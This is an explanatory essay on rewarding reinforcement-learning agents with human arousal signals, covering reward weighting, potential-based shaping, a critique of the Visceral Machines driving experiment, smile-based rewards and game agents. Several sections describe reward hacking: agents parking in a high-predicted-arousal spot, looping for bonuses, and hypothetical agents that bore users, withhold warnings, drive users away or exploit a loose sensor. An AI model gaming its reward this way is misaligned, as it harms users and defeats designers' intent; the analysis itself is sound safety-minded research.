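| Standing still | 0 | 0.9 | **0.72** | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Moderate speed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.66 | **0.62** | 0.56 |
| High speed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.46 | **0.73** |

Standing still and driving at moderate speed give the same reward when 0.9(1 − λ) = 0.5λ + 0.7(1 − λ), which gives λ = 2/7, or about 0.29. Moderate and high speed give the same reward at λ = 6/11, or about 0.55. So an agent that learns the best behaviour stands still when λ is below 0.29, drives at moderate speed when it is between 0.29 and 0.55, and drives fast when it is above 0.55.

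The behaviour changes in jumps. Raising λ from 0.30 to 0.50 has no effect, while raising it from 0.54 to 0.56 switches the car from moderate to high speed. Sometimes no weight produces moderate speed. If calmness at moderate speed were 0.45 instead of 0.7, the car would switch straight from standing still to high speed at a λ of about 0.44.

The thresholds also depend on the units, and would fall to about 0.04 and 0.11 if the designer measured speed on a scale ten times larger. A weight such as 0.25, one of those McDuff and Kapoor tried in their driving simulation, therefore means little without the scales of both rewards.

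The standing-still outcome has occurred in simulation. McDuff and Kapoor observed that at low λ their car stayed safe but barely moved.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward designers met this problem before anyone trained an agent on pulse recordings. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding program for heading towards a goal but did not punish it for heading away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), simplify the case. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever.

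Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a bonus needs in order to avoid this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Klassen's bicycle has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route still add 3 for a move forward, but they also subtract 3 for a move back. Going forward and back now costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

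The same cancellation happens on any path. Over a run from $s_0$ to $s_T$, each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$F(s_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The designer sets the potential of the final state to zero if the run ends, and discounting shrinks the first term to zero if it never does. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it because $s_0$ is the state where the run starts. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best.

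A plain calmness bonus, which rewards the agent at every step for how calm the current scene is, does not have this form. If it did, the calmness of $s'$ would equal $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Calmness depends only on where the car arrives, so all the states from which it can reach $s'$ in one step would need the same potential. If the car can also stay where it is, $s'$ is one of those states, so neighbouring states would have equal potentials. In a connected maze, all states would then have the same potential, which is possible only if every scene is equally calm.

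Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary, in the sense that any other bonus may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a bonus is not always harmful. For example, the plain calmness bonus in the three-speed case does no harm above λ = 0.55, where fast driving is best with or without it.

### Predicted calmness as a potential

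A designer could keep McDuff and Kapoor's network and use the pulse amplitude it predicts, a measure of calmness, as the potential $\Phi$. With γ = 0.99, driving from an open space with predicted calmness 0.9 into a narrow gap with 0.1 earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.9, or about −0.80. Coming out into a space with 0.7 earns 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.1, or about +0.59. The agent still gets a negative reward on entering the gap, before any crash.

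However, standing still is no longer attractive. In the open space it would earn −0.009 a step, or −0.9 in total with discounting, whereas a plain bonus of 0.9 a step adds up to 90. In the three-speed example, fast driving would be best at every λ above zero.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the set of best policies stays the same whether or not the potential is correct, so a network that predicts poorly could slow learning but could not make a worse policy best. McDuff and Kapoor did not try the potential form. They compared their network with what they call reward shaping, but this was also a plain bonus, given at every step for distance from the walls.

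The potential form suits a designer who wants calmness only to help the car learn faster. If passengers' comfort matters in itself, it belongs in the task reward, because the potential form's guarantee prevents the agent from giving up any speed for calm.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is about the best policy, which an agent may take a long time to find or never find. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonus affects Q-learning in the same way as starting the estimates at $Q(s,a)=\Phi(s)$ and giving no bonus. An agent with calmness as its potential therefore starts with a guess that calm scenes are good, which experience then corrects. The guess is useful if calm scenes usually lead to high task reward. The proof covers estimates kept in a table and may not hold exactly for neural networks like McDuff and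 Kapoor's.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agents saw only the nearby squares of a small grid and had to cross a line of lava through a single opening. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. They compared the bonuses by success rate averaged over training, with ten runs for each.

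| Bonus | Average success | Episodes ending in lava, early in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% |
| Potential: shortest open path to the goal | 0.84 | 28.9% |
| Potential: straight-line distance | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Straight-line distance, with lower potential next to lava | 0.47 | 56.3% |
| Plain bonus for getting closer | 0.00 | 7.7% |

The path potential clearly helped, but the straight-line potential did not differ reliably from having no bonus. The plain bonus failed in all ten runs, and in ten more on an easier grid, because it made moving back and forth between two squares worth about as much as reaching the goal.

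The version that lowers potential next to lava is the closest to an alarm signal, and it made no detectable difference to learning. One likely reason is that the opening is in the same row as the lava, so the agent also lost potential on the correct route. A reward based on a driver's tension could have the same flaw, because McDuff and Kapoor's network predicts low pulse amplitude in tight spaces, and an agent may have to pass through one to reach the exit of a maze.

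The lava deaths show another effect that the theorem doesn't cover. The distance potentials were negative, and the potential at the end of an episode has to be zero, so stepping into lava raised the potential and produced a reward. This cancels out over a whole episode, but an untrained agent hasn't yet learned that. The same could happen with arousal $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer could use either $\Phi=1-a$ or $\Phi=-a$, which differ only by a constant and have the same best policy. In a tense scene with $a = 0.9$, a crash that ends the episode would earn −0.1 with $\Phi=1-a$ and +0.9 with $\Phi=-a$. I expect more early crashes with $-a$, but I derived this from the formula and not from an experiment with arousal.

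An agent can fail to learn even with a good potential. On the easier grid, with a narrower view, three of ten agents with the path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten agents without a bonus learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried shifting the potential by a constant, but this did not solve the problem, and they did not determine the cause.

### Fading the bonus

Reducing a plain bonus during training also limits its effect. McDuff and Kapoor tried this with λ = 1 − 1/N, where N is the episode number. Only arousal counts in the first episode, the two rewards count equally in the second, and by the hundredth the arousal reward has a weight of 1%. In the three-speed example, standing still would be best in the first episode, moderate speed in the second and high speed from the third onwards. A real agent learns more slowly than that, so some of its early caution would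 probably last longer.

A bonus that fades to zero preserves the best policy in the end, because the agent finishes training on the task reward alone. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that fading the bonus later gives the agent its help for longer, but also means the agent spends longer learning the wrong goal.

A potential-based bonus can fade too. Let $w$ be its weight at one step and $w'$ its weight at the next. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the bonus has to be $\gamma w'\Phi(s')-w\Phi(s)$. If the designer instead multiplies the whole bonus by $w$, neighbouring terms no longer cancel. This problem does not arise if the weight changes only between episodes, as in McDuff and Kapoor's schedule.

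Forbes and colleagues' method, described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), keeps the bonus at full strength until the last step of an episode, then subtracts everything the agent has collected from it. A car that stood still to collect a bonus for calmness would lose that whole bonus at the end. In two small grid worlds, this stopped agents from settling on a worse policy. The method requires that the bonus at each step not depend on later actions, and a pulse reading meets this condition. The method did less well in Montezuma's Revenge, a long and difficult video game, where Bahrpeyma reports that corrections of this type did no better than exploring without a bonus.

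### Lowering, raising or holding arousal

So far the aim has been to keep arousal low. The table shows the arousal reward at four moments in one invented drive under each of the three aims, with a target of 0.5.

| Moment | Arousal $a$ | Lower: $1-a$ | Raise: $a$ | Hold at 0.5: $1-\lvert a-0.5\rvert$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parked | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Straight road | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
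| Fast bend | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Near miss | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The rewards for lowering and raising arousal always add up to 1, so they rank the four moments in opposite orders. A designer could use the same recording to train a car to park or to seek out near misses, and has to choose between the two formulas on grounds other than the recording.

The target-tracking reward is 0.6 for both the parked car and the near miss, so an agent that receives only the reward can't tell whether arousal is too low or too high. Its observations also need to include the arousal reading.

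The potential form also fails when the agent's only task is to hold arousal at a target, as in therapy software that keeps a patient's anxiety near a chosen level. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts a direct tracking reward, which rewards being near the target, with its potential form, which rewards getting nearer. Suppose a patient's arousal rises from 0.2 to the target of 0.5. The potential rises from 0.7 to 1, so with γ = 0.99 the agent receives 0.29 once and then loses 0.01 for every further step at the target. Over the whole session, the discounted total is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can't learn from it which actions are better.

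With a plain bonus, adding a constant can change what the agent learns whenever the agent can end the episode. Suppose a maze exit is worth 10 points, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Leaving through an exit one step away earns 5 points from the task, while standing still forever at calmness 0.9 earns 45, so the car never leaves. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes and delayed endings. The designer could use $-a$ instead of $1-a$, so that every step is penalised. The agent would then benefit from ending the episode early, even by crashing if the penalty for a crash is too small.

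### Frozen models and live readings

A reward model that is trained once on recordings and never updated can be wrong about scenes that were not recorded. Training the agent makes this worse, because the agent seeks out the scenes with the highest predicted reward, including those where the model's prediction is too high. Suppose 1,000 scenes all have a true calmness of 0.5, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.82 on average, and it will be higher still if the agent searches more scenes.

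In *Affectively Framework*, Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues (2024) trained game-playing agents to raise arousal as predicted by a frozen model based on recordings of human players. With no reward for playing well, the agents exploited the model by quickly finding an area near the start with high predicted arousal and staying there, scoring zero in all three games. In the platform game, human players' arousal had risen sharply at the start. Someone who stood there for two minutes would probably lose interest, but the model kept predicting high arousal. Nobody measured people's arousal while they watched these agents, so the size of the error is unknown.

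This fits a wider pattern. When a reward only approximates what the designer wants, an agent can find an easy way to earn it that the designer overlooked. Forbes and colleagues list examples that don't involve arousal: a racing agent that repeatedly crashed into obstacles for points, a soccer robot that vibrated next to the ball because touching it earned a reward, and a curious agent that got stuck watching a screen of random images.

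Retraining the model on new recordings can correct some errors, but it also changes the reward during training. *Reward-Zero* (2026) warns that rewards that change or depend on learned representations can break the assumptions behind potential-based shaping. Bahrpeyma identifies one way this happens in the many agents that store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program recomputes the potential of the arrival state with the new model but keeps the old value for the departure state, the potentials no longer cancel.

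A live signal avoids the problem of unrecorded scenes because the sensor measures the person's actual response, but the agent can now change the person. The failures below are derived from the formulas, not from observations.

An agent rewarded for low arousal could learn to bore its user. A dull conversation or a very slow ride earns nearly the full reward, and so does withholding a warning that would alarm the user. An agent rewarded for high arousal could learn to frustrate or startle people.

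People may also leave. Suppose the reward is $-a$, and a user whose arousal stays at 0.3 would remain for a long session if left undisturbed. With γ = 0.99, the agent's discounted return is about −30. If the agent instead keeps the user alarmed, at full arousal, for five steps and the user then leaves, the return is about −4.9, so the agent does better by driving the user away. With $1-a$, the agent benefits from keeping the user there, even after they want to stop.

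Removing the sensor could also earn a reward. A loose electrode reduces the measured skin conductance, which looks like calm, whereas a missing pulse wave looks like strong arousal. The designer therefore needs a separate check that the sensor is working.

Boring the user is probably the easiest of these failures for an agent to learn. Doing nothing is a simple action that an agent is likely to try early, and it affects arousal every time, whereas driving a user away takes a sequence of actions and happens at most once per session.

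## Simulated driving with a reward learned from drivers' pulse

McDuff and Kapoor presented *Visceral Machines*, the founding experiment on arousal rewards for driving, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. Their results support their claims that a reward learned from drivers' pulse makes a simulated car learn faster and crash less while it is learning. It is less clear that the pulse caused these improvements, because the arousal reward also gives the car points for every step it survives, and a reward unrelated to the body could do the same.

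### Recordings of four drivers

In AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles, four licensed drivers (two men and two women aged 31 to 37) each spent about 20 minutes looking for the exit of a maze with walls and ramps. An optical sensor on the index finger of the non-dominant hand recorded each driver's pulse about 52 times a second, and the computer saved the driver's view 20 times a second.

| Driver | Driving experience | How stressful was it? | Frames | Minutes | Test error |
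| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 years | A lot | 28,968 | 24 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 20 years | A lot | 23,005 | 19 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 7 years | A little | 23,789 | 20 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 15 years | A little | 25,972 | 22 | 0.116 |
| All | | | 101,734 | 85 | 0.115 |

The pulse has only one height per heartbeat, so the roughly 101,700 frames provide less data than their number suggests. At 70 beats a minute, 85 minutes of driving gives roughly 6,000 heights, each covering about 17 frames that look almost the same.

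Because McDuff and Kapoor asked the drivers about stress only once, after the drive, the recordings can't show whether the pulse shrank at a given moment because the driver was afraid, concentrating or working hard at the steering. All four drivers reported some stress, so it is reasonable to think fear or tension played a part.

### Predicting the pulse from the driver's view

The reward model is a neural network that predicts pulse amplitude, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before, from the driver's view, reduced to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels. Seven convolutional layers pick out visual patterns such as edges and surfaces, and an eighth layer combines those patterns into the prediction.

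McDuff and Kapoor trained one network for each of the four drivers and a fifth on all four together. They used the first 75% of each recording for training and the last 25% for testing. Splitting by time was the right choice, because with a random split nearly every test frame would have had a near-identical neighbour in the training set, and the network could have scored well by remembering it. But the test still used the same drivers in the same maze a few minutes later, so it doesn't show how well the networks would work for other people or on other roads.

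The error in the table is the root mean square error:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i-a_i)^2}$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the predicted amplitude for frame $i$, $a_i$ the measured one and $n$ the number of test frames. On the training frames the error was below 0.1 for every network. For driver 1 it rose to 0.189 on the test frames, the worst result of the five.

Errors of this size are hard to judge without knowing how much the pulse varied. If a driver's pulse amplitude has a standard deviation of 0.1, a program that ignores the picture and always predicts the average also has an error of 0.1. The published table compares the networks with a "random" baseline but does not define it. If "random" means guesses drawn evenly between 0 and 1, their mean squared error is exactly 1/12 higher than that of always guessing 0.5. The baseline's error for driver 1 would then imply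 that always guessing 0.5 gives an error of about 0.178, slightly lower than the network's 0.189.

McDuff and Kapoor did not make that calculation, and it depends on what "random" means. Even if it is right, the network may have learned something useful about driver 1. Pulse amplitude drifts as the hand cools or the sensor shifts, so the whole signal could have been lower in the last six minutes than earlier. The network might then rank tense and calm scenes correctly but get the overall level wrong. The correlation between predicted and measured amplitude on the test frames would be a better guide, since a reward mostly has to rank scenes correctly.

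Some direct evidence suggests that the ranking is sensible. When McDuff and Kapoor sorted test frames by predicted pulse amplitude, the frames with the lowest predictions showed the car close to walls or turning in tight spaces. The network also predicted low amplitudes when the car approached obstacles without touching them. So it had learned to tell cramped scenes from open ones, at least in this maze.

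The timing is probably less precise. McDuff and Kapoor matched pulse and video by the computer's clock, but the vessels in the finger take time to narrow and widen. In the recording described at the start, the pulse stayed small for about fifteen seconds around a collision. Some frames from the end of such a period must show safe road while the pulse is still weak, and the network learns from those too.

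### Training the car

The agent was a deep Q-network that received the camera image and chose from a fixed set of steering angles. McDuff and Kapoor trained it on three tasks. The task reward at each step was the car's current speed in the speed task and its straight-line distance from the starting point in the distance task. In the goal task, the reward was 10 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. In all three tasks, a collision gave −10 and ended the episode.

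McDuff and Kapoor weighted the task reward by λ and the predicted pulse amplitude by 1 − λ. They repeated the training ten times for each setting and averaged the learning curves. Every reported curve comes from the network for driver 1, which had the highest test error. They write that the other networks gave similar results, and they take this as a sign that the method generalises across people.

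The test errors of the networks ranged from 0.10 to 0.19, so a less favourable reading of their similar results is that the accuracy of the predictions hardly matters. The benefit could then come from something all the networks share, such as an output that is nearly always positive.

### Results at different weights

In all three tasks, cars trained on a mixture of the task reward and the predicted pulse collected task reward sooner than cars trained on the task reward alone (λ = 1) or the predicted pulse alone (λ = 0). Middle values such as λ = 0.25 worked best. With higher values, the car eventually did the task well but needed longer training. With low values, it soon learned to avoid collisions but moved very little.

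One would expect the arousal reward to help most on the goal task, because that task's own reward is sparse. The improvement on the speed task is more surprising. That task already gives a reward at every step, so the arousal reward must help in some way other than filling in missing rewards.

McDuff and Kapoor measured safety by episode length, since a collision ends the episode. Low values of λ gave longer episodes earlier in training, while high values brought little improvement. Episode length is an imperfect measure because a car that hardly moves can last a long time without driving well. In a hypothetical example, a car that moves 1 metre per step and crashes after 400 steps has covered 400 metres, while one that moves 5 metres per step and crashes after 100 steps has covered 500. The second car crashes four times as often per step but less often per metre.

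Results on the speed task partly address the worry that the car is just timid. The sum of the speeds at every step of an episode is proportional to the distance driven before the crash, so a higher task reward per episode at λ = 0.25 means that the car covers more road per collision, which is a real gain in safety. However, the curves for reward and episode length are not independent evidence, because a car that survives longer, for whatever reason, has more steps in which to collect task reward.

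*Toward Emotionally Intelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Microsoft Research's account of the work for general readers, makes the stronger claim that rewards from events "are not necessary for the agent to learn". This is true of learning to stay away from walls. But a car with λ = 0 gets no reward for going anywhere, and McDuff and Kapoor's own curves show it doing worse on the task than cars with a mixture of rewards.

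The fading schedule from the previous section, λ = 1 − 1/N in episode N, jumps from 0 in the first episode to 0.5 in the second, skipping 0.25, the fixed value that worked best. The arousal reward's weight averages only about 5% over the first hundred episodes, so any lasting benefit would have to come from what the car learned in the first few.

### Paying the car to survive

The predicted pulse amplitude runs from 0 to 1 and is never negative, apart from small errors at the bottom of the scale, so the car receives some reward at every step until it crashes, even in the tensest part of the maze. McDuff and Kapoor don't discuss the effect of this by itself, but we can work it out from their formula.

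Imagine a useless network that predicts the same amplitude $c$ for every picture. The car then receives a constant bonus $b=(1-\lambda)c$ at each step. If it drives safely for $T$ steps and then crashes, the discounted total of the bonus is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t b=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The term $b/(1-\gamma)$ is the same whatever the car does, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The remaining term is a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of the crash, so adding a constant bonus to every step is equivalent to increasing the penalty for collisions.

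Suppose $c=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.99$, which are invented but plausible values. At λ = 0.25 the bonus is then 0.525 a step, and losing it is equivalent to a crash penalty of 52.5. The explicit penalty is only 10, and if it belongs to the task reward, as the description suggests, λ reduces it to 2.5, for a total of 55. Since λ also reduces the rest of the task reward to a quarter, this is the same problem as training on the task reward alone with a collision reward of −220 instead of −10.

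| λ | Equivalent collision reward, γ = 0.95 | Equivalent collision reward, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.75 | −15 | −33 |
| 0.5 | −24 | −80 |
| 0.25 | −52 | −220 |
| 0.1 | −136 | −640 |

The conclusion would still hold if McDuff and Kapoor instead added the −10 outside the mixture, because the figure for λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.99 would then be −250.

A useless network could thus produce much of the reported pattern. At λ = 1, a crash carries a small penalty and the car learns caution slowly. As λ falls, the penalty grows and episodes get longer. Near λ = 0, the task reward has almost no weight, so little discourages the car from avoiding risk by barely moving. The best results would come at intermediate values of λ.

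The constant part of the reward may also be larger than the part that varies with the scene. Suppose the network predicts 0.3 in a narrow gap and 0.7 elsewhere. At λ = 0.25, the car loses about 2.9 in reward by spending ten steps in the gap, and 52.5 by crashing when it could otherwise have driven forever. An untrained car loses less by crashing because it would probably have crashed soon anyway. If it can expect only 20 more steps, it loses about 9.6. The loss from the gap is then a larger share of the total, which fits McDuff and Kapoor's view that the network's signal matters most early in training.

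If reaching the goal ends the episode in the goal task, the car can collect more reward by never reaching it, as in the earlier example of the maze exit. With an average amplitude of 0.7 and γ = 0.99, this is true for any λ below 0.875. Yet McDuff and Kapoor report better learning on this task with middle values of λ. Perhaps the episode continued after the goal. Or perhaps the cars had not finished learning and reached the goal more often only because they survived long enough to come across it. In the second case, more training could have made them worse at the task.

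### The comparison with distance to the wall

McDuff and Kapoor asked whether their network did anything more than estimate the distance to the nearest wall. To test this, they replaced the predicted pulse with the bonus

$$1-e^{-d}$$

where $d$ is the exact distance to the wall, taken from the simulator. They kept λ at 0.25 and used the speed task. The car with the pulse network collected more task reward and had longer episodes.

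This comparison partly answers the objection about survival. The distance bonus also lies between 0 and 1, so it too rewards the car for each step before a crash. If only this reward for surviving mattered, and both bonuses had about the same average, the two cars should have done about equally well. They didn't, which suggests that the pattern of the network's predictions helped.

But the averages may have differed, and the formula for the distance bonus is sensitive to the unit of length. In metres, the bonus is 0.39 at half a metre, 0.63 at one metre and 0.95 at three, so it gives a car almost no information beyond three metres from a wall. In centimetres, the bonus would be above 0.99 everywhere except within five centimetres of a wall, making it nearly constant for the comparison. McDuff and Kapoor report one formula at one weight, λ, which worked well for the pulse network. A distance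 bonus that changed more gradually or used its own best λ might have closed the gap.

They attribute the network's advantage to its ability to capture the context of driving in confined spaces, such as the danger of turning at high speed and rolling over. Their description suggests that the network works from single images, which give little indication of speed. An image does show whether the camera is tilted, a ramp lies ahead or there is room to turn. These cues seem a more likely source of the advantage, and a distance sensor would miss them.

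Further controls would show how much the pulse contributes. The simplest is a car that receives the network's average prediction as a constant bonus. Another is a car trained on the task reward alone, with a much larger penalty for collisions. The most informative control would use a network trained on the same video with the pulse recording shifted by several minutes. This network would have the same architecture and a similar range of outputs, but the pulse it learned from would not match the video. If a car trained with it learned as quickly as one trained with the original network, the drivers' pulse would not be the reason for the improvement.

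I think that, without these controls, the experiment is good evidence for using a dense reward that discourages crashing and driving into cramped scenes, but much weaker evidence that this reward has to come from a person's pulse.

### A reward learned from smiles

A car that has to explore needs a reason to go somewhere as well as a reason to avoid danger, and pleasure could provide one. McDuff and Kapoor mention earlier work by Jaques and colleagues (2018), who used people's facial expressions as feedback for a program that draws sketches. After training on smiles, the program produced sketches that made viewers show more positive expressions.

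Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2021), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, applied the same idea to the simulated car. They recorded people's spontaneous smiles, trained a network to predict positive feeling from the driving scene, and used the prediction as an intrinsic reward for exploring the maze. Unlike the pulse reward, which was meant to help the car learn to drive, the smile reward was meant to help it collect useful pictures.

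The car first drove under the smile-based policy and recorded what its camera saw. Zadok and colleagues then trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, on those pictures without any human labels. They reused what it had learned for three computer-vision tasks, including estimating how far away things are, and compared the results with those from pictures gathered under several other driving policies.

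With the smile reward, the car drove for longer, covered more of the maze and had fewer collisions. Networks trained on its pictures also learned the vision tasks faster, probably because a car that covers more ground records more kinds of scene instead of many pictures of the wall it is stuck against. Any reward that makes the car cover more of the maze could bring some of the same benefit, so the vision tasks are only indirect evidence about the smile reward.

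Smiles have an advantage over the pulse as a measure of feeling, because facial muscles were the best sign of valence in the picture experiments. But people also smile out of embarrassment, and some laugh when they crash a simulated car because nobody gets hurt. A network trained on those smiles would learn to associate crashes with enjoyment. Collisions fell, which suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

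If the car collects a positive reward at every step until it crashes, a reward based on smiles may also lead to longer drives and fewer collisions, even when the predictions carry no information. The effect would be smaller than with the pulse if the predicted values are usually low, as they would be for people who smile only occasionally. At an average of 0.1 instead of 0.7, the equivalent crash penalty is a seventh as large.

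The network that Zadok and colleagues released has two outputs, one for positive feeling based on smiles and one for negative feeling based on the pulse method of *Visceral Machines*. In principle, a designer could use these to reward a fast bend that people enjoyed and penalize an equally arousing near miss. For legal reasons, the recordings are not public, so other researchers can use the finished network to drive a car but can't retrain it or run the control with shifted recordings on the same data.

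### Later work on driving

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no independent replication of *Visceral Machines*, though one could exist elsewhere. The main result seems to be based on work by one laboratory in one maze and, for the published curves, on 24 minutes of one man's pulse.

Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of fear but stopped using human recordings. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and Ororbia (2025) generate a fear-like reward using a neural network with added memory, inspired by the early development of the amygdala, a brain region involved in responses to threat. They tested it on a simulated pavement where dying ends the episode without a penalty, so the agent gets no direct sign that it did something wrong. With the fear reward, the agent learned to avoid dying and solved the task. Since this reward worked without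 pulse measurements, a reward learned from drivers' pulse would have to work better to justify the recordings.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines fear with a formula and uses it as a soft penalty on actions that are likely to lead to danger or very uncertain outcomes. It also addresses how large a penalty must be for every run with a safety violation to score lower than every safe run, a question McDuff and Kapoor left open. The required penalty can be large. In an invented example, suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a reckless car crashes after 100 steps. By then, it may have collected a discounted reward of up to 63. Discounting reduces a penalty 100 steps away to 37% of its value, so the crash penalty must be at least 173 for the car to score lower than a safe car that received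 no reward. The penalty of −10 in *Visceral Machines* is far smaller, though the reward for surviving makes up much of the difference.

Engineers can base a comfort reward on the car's motion. The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards a safe gap to the car ahead and a long time to collision, and subtracts the square of the jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. This reward takes little compute and doesn't depend on the temperature of anyone's hands, but the designer has to guess what passengers dislike. Bodily recordings could be more useful for checking such guesses than for replacing them.

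Chronis, Sardianos and colleagues (2021), in *A driving profile recommender system for autonomous driving*, tried to balance stress against excitement. Their agent switches between conservative, normal and aggressive versions of an autopilot in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It gets a reward of 1 for each step in which the driver's stress is low (target below 0.2) and excitement is high (target above 0.4), and penalties for crashes and late arrivals. Scoring stress and excitement separately avoids the problem that a thrill and a fright look the same in a single arousal signal.

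The experiment used three imaginary drivers instead of people. Chronis and colleagues calculated each driver's stress and excitement from the car's speed and rate of turning, using different curves for each driver. Driver A is easily stressed, B is average and C is resilient. On nine routes, they compared the learning agent with a fixed autopilot for each driver: conservative for A, normal for B and aggressive for C. The table gives the averages per route.

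| Driver and method | Stress | Excitement | Time | Steps with stress above 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, fixed | 0.10 | 0.41 | 140.0 | 503 |
| A, learned | 0.16 | 0.57 | 99.8 | 262 |
| B, fixed | 0.10 | 0.49 | 81.1 | 316 |
| B, learned | 0.06 | 0.28 | 98.2 | 101 |
| C, fixed | 0.08 | 0.48 | 81.1 | 233 |
| C, learned | 0.06 | 0.12 | 97.8 | 57 |

The agent cut the number of highly stressful steps for all three drivers. Driver A's average stress rose, but A also arrived 29% sooner and was more excited. Journey times for B and C rose by about a fifth, according to Chronis and colleagues' table, although they write that these times fell slightly. B and C's excitement also fell well below the target of 0.4, which the fixed autopilots had met on average.

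With the trained agents, journey times are nearly the same for all three drivers, at 98 to 100, whereas the fixed autopilots took 140 for A and 81 for the others. Chronis and colleagues trained a separate agent for each driver, but the agents seem to have learned to drive similarly, in a way that suited A but bored C. A resilient driver could presumably have enjoyed a faster ride without much stress, and personalising the car was meant to discover this.

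*AI-as-a-Service Toolkit for Human-Centered Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (De Caro, Bano and colleagues, 2022) connects a similar agent to a real person. The user sits in front of the CARLA simulator with electrodes on two fingers. A small recurrent network, trained on a public set of stress recordings, continuously estimates the user's stress from skin conductance, and the agent picks a conservative, normal or aggressive driving style to lower that stress. The device also measures pulse, and a camera tracks 68 points on the user's face, but the stress estimate uses only skin conductance.

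This design drops the separate measure of excitement, so the agent may slow down for a bend that the user enjoys. The facial data could help distinguish enjoyment from stress, since the camera is already running. De Caro and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and do not report testing whether it lowered anyone's stress.

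## Game-playing agents rewarded for human arousal ratings

Matthew Barthet, Ahmed Khalifa, Antonios Liapis and Georgios Yannakakis, at the University of Malta, train game-playing agents to seek human arousal or to imitate it, whereas McDuff and Kapoor's car learned to avoid scenes that made people tense. Their signal comes from players who watched footage of their own game and continuously rated how aroused they were, rather than from bodily recordings.

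Unlike sensor readings, arousal ratings aren't affected by a cold hand or a loose electrode, and researchers can collect them online from many people without special equipment. But a rating depends on how the player remembers the game and understands the word "arousal", and it leaves out reactions the player didn't notice. Ratings also share the main weakness of skin conductance, since a furious player and a delighted one can both report high arousal.

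### The ratings and the lookup

The ratings come from the Arousal Video Game Annotation dataset (AGAIN). *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (Barthet, Branco and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contains 1,100 videos of nine games, rated by 124 crowd workers. The rating scale had no upper or lower limit, so the researchers rescaled each session separately. A value of 0.8 is therefore high only for that player in that session, as with McDuff and Kapoor's rescaled pulse.

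Most of the experiments use a rally game from the AGAIN dataset. The player races three computer-driven cars. The dataset has 108 usable sessions of this game, divided into quarter-second intervals. Each interval has an arousal value and 32 game features, such as speed, collisions and score.

A program has no arousal to rate, so the researchers assign it a value from human players' ratings. They find the five recorded moments most similar to the program's current situation and average the ratings for those moments, giving closer matches more weight. In these studies, "the agent's arousal" means this average, which is an estimate of what people felt in similar situations.

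### How Go-Blend searches

Their method, Go-Blend, adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm that did very well on Montezuma's Revenge and other games with sparse rewards. It keeps an archive of the game states it has reached, each with the actions that lead there and two rewards, one for playing and one for arousal. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a state from the archive, normally at random.
2. Return to that state by reloading it or replaying its actions.
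3. Explore from there with a short series of random actions, 25 in the main rally experiment.
4. Save each new state. If the archive already contains the state, replace the old version when the new one has a higher reward, or the same reward with fewer actions.

The archive groups similar situations. For the rally game, it distinguishes two speeds, six directions, the part of the track, the lap and whether an opponent is close, which gives at most 4,800 states for two laps.

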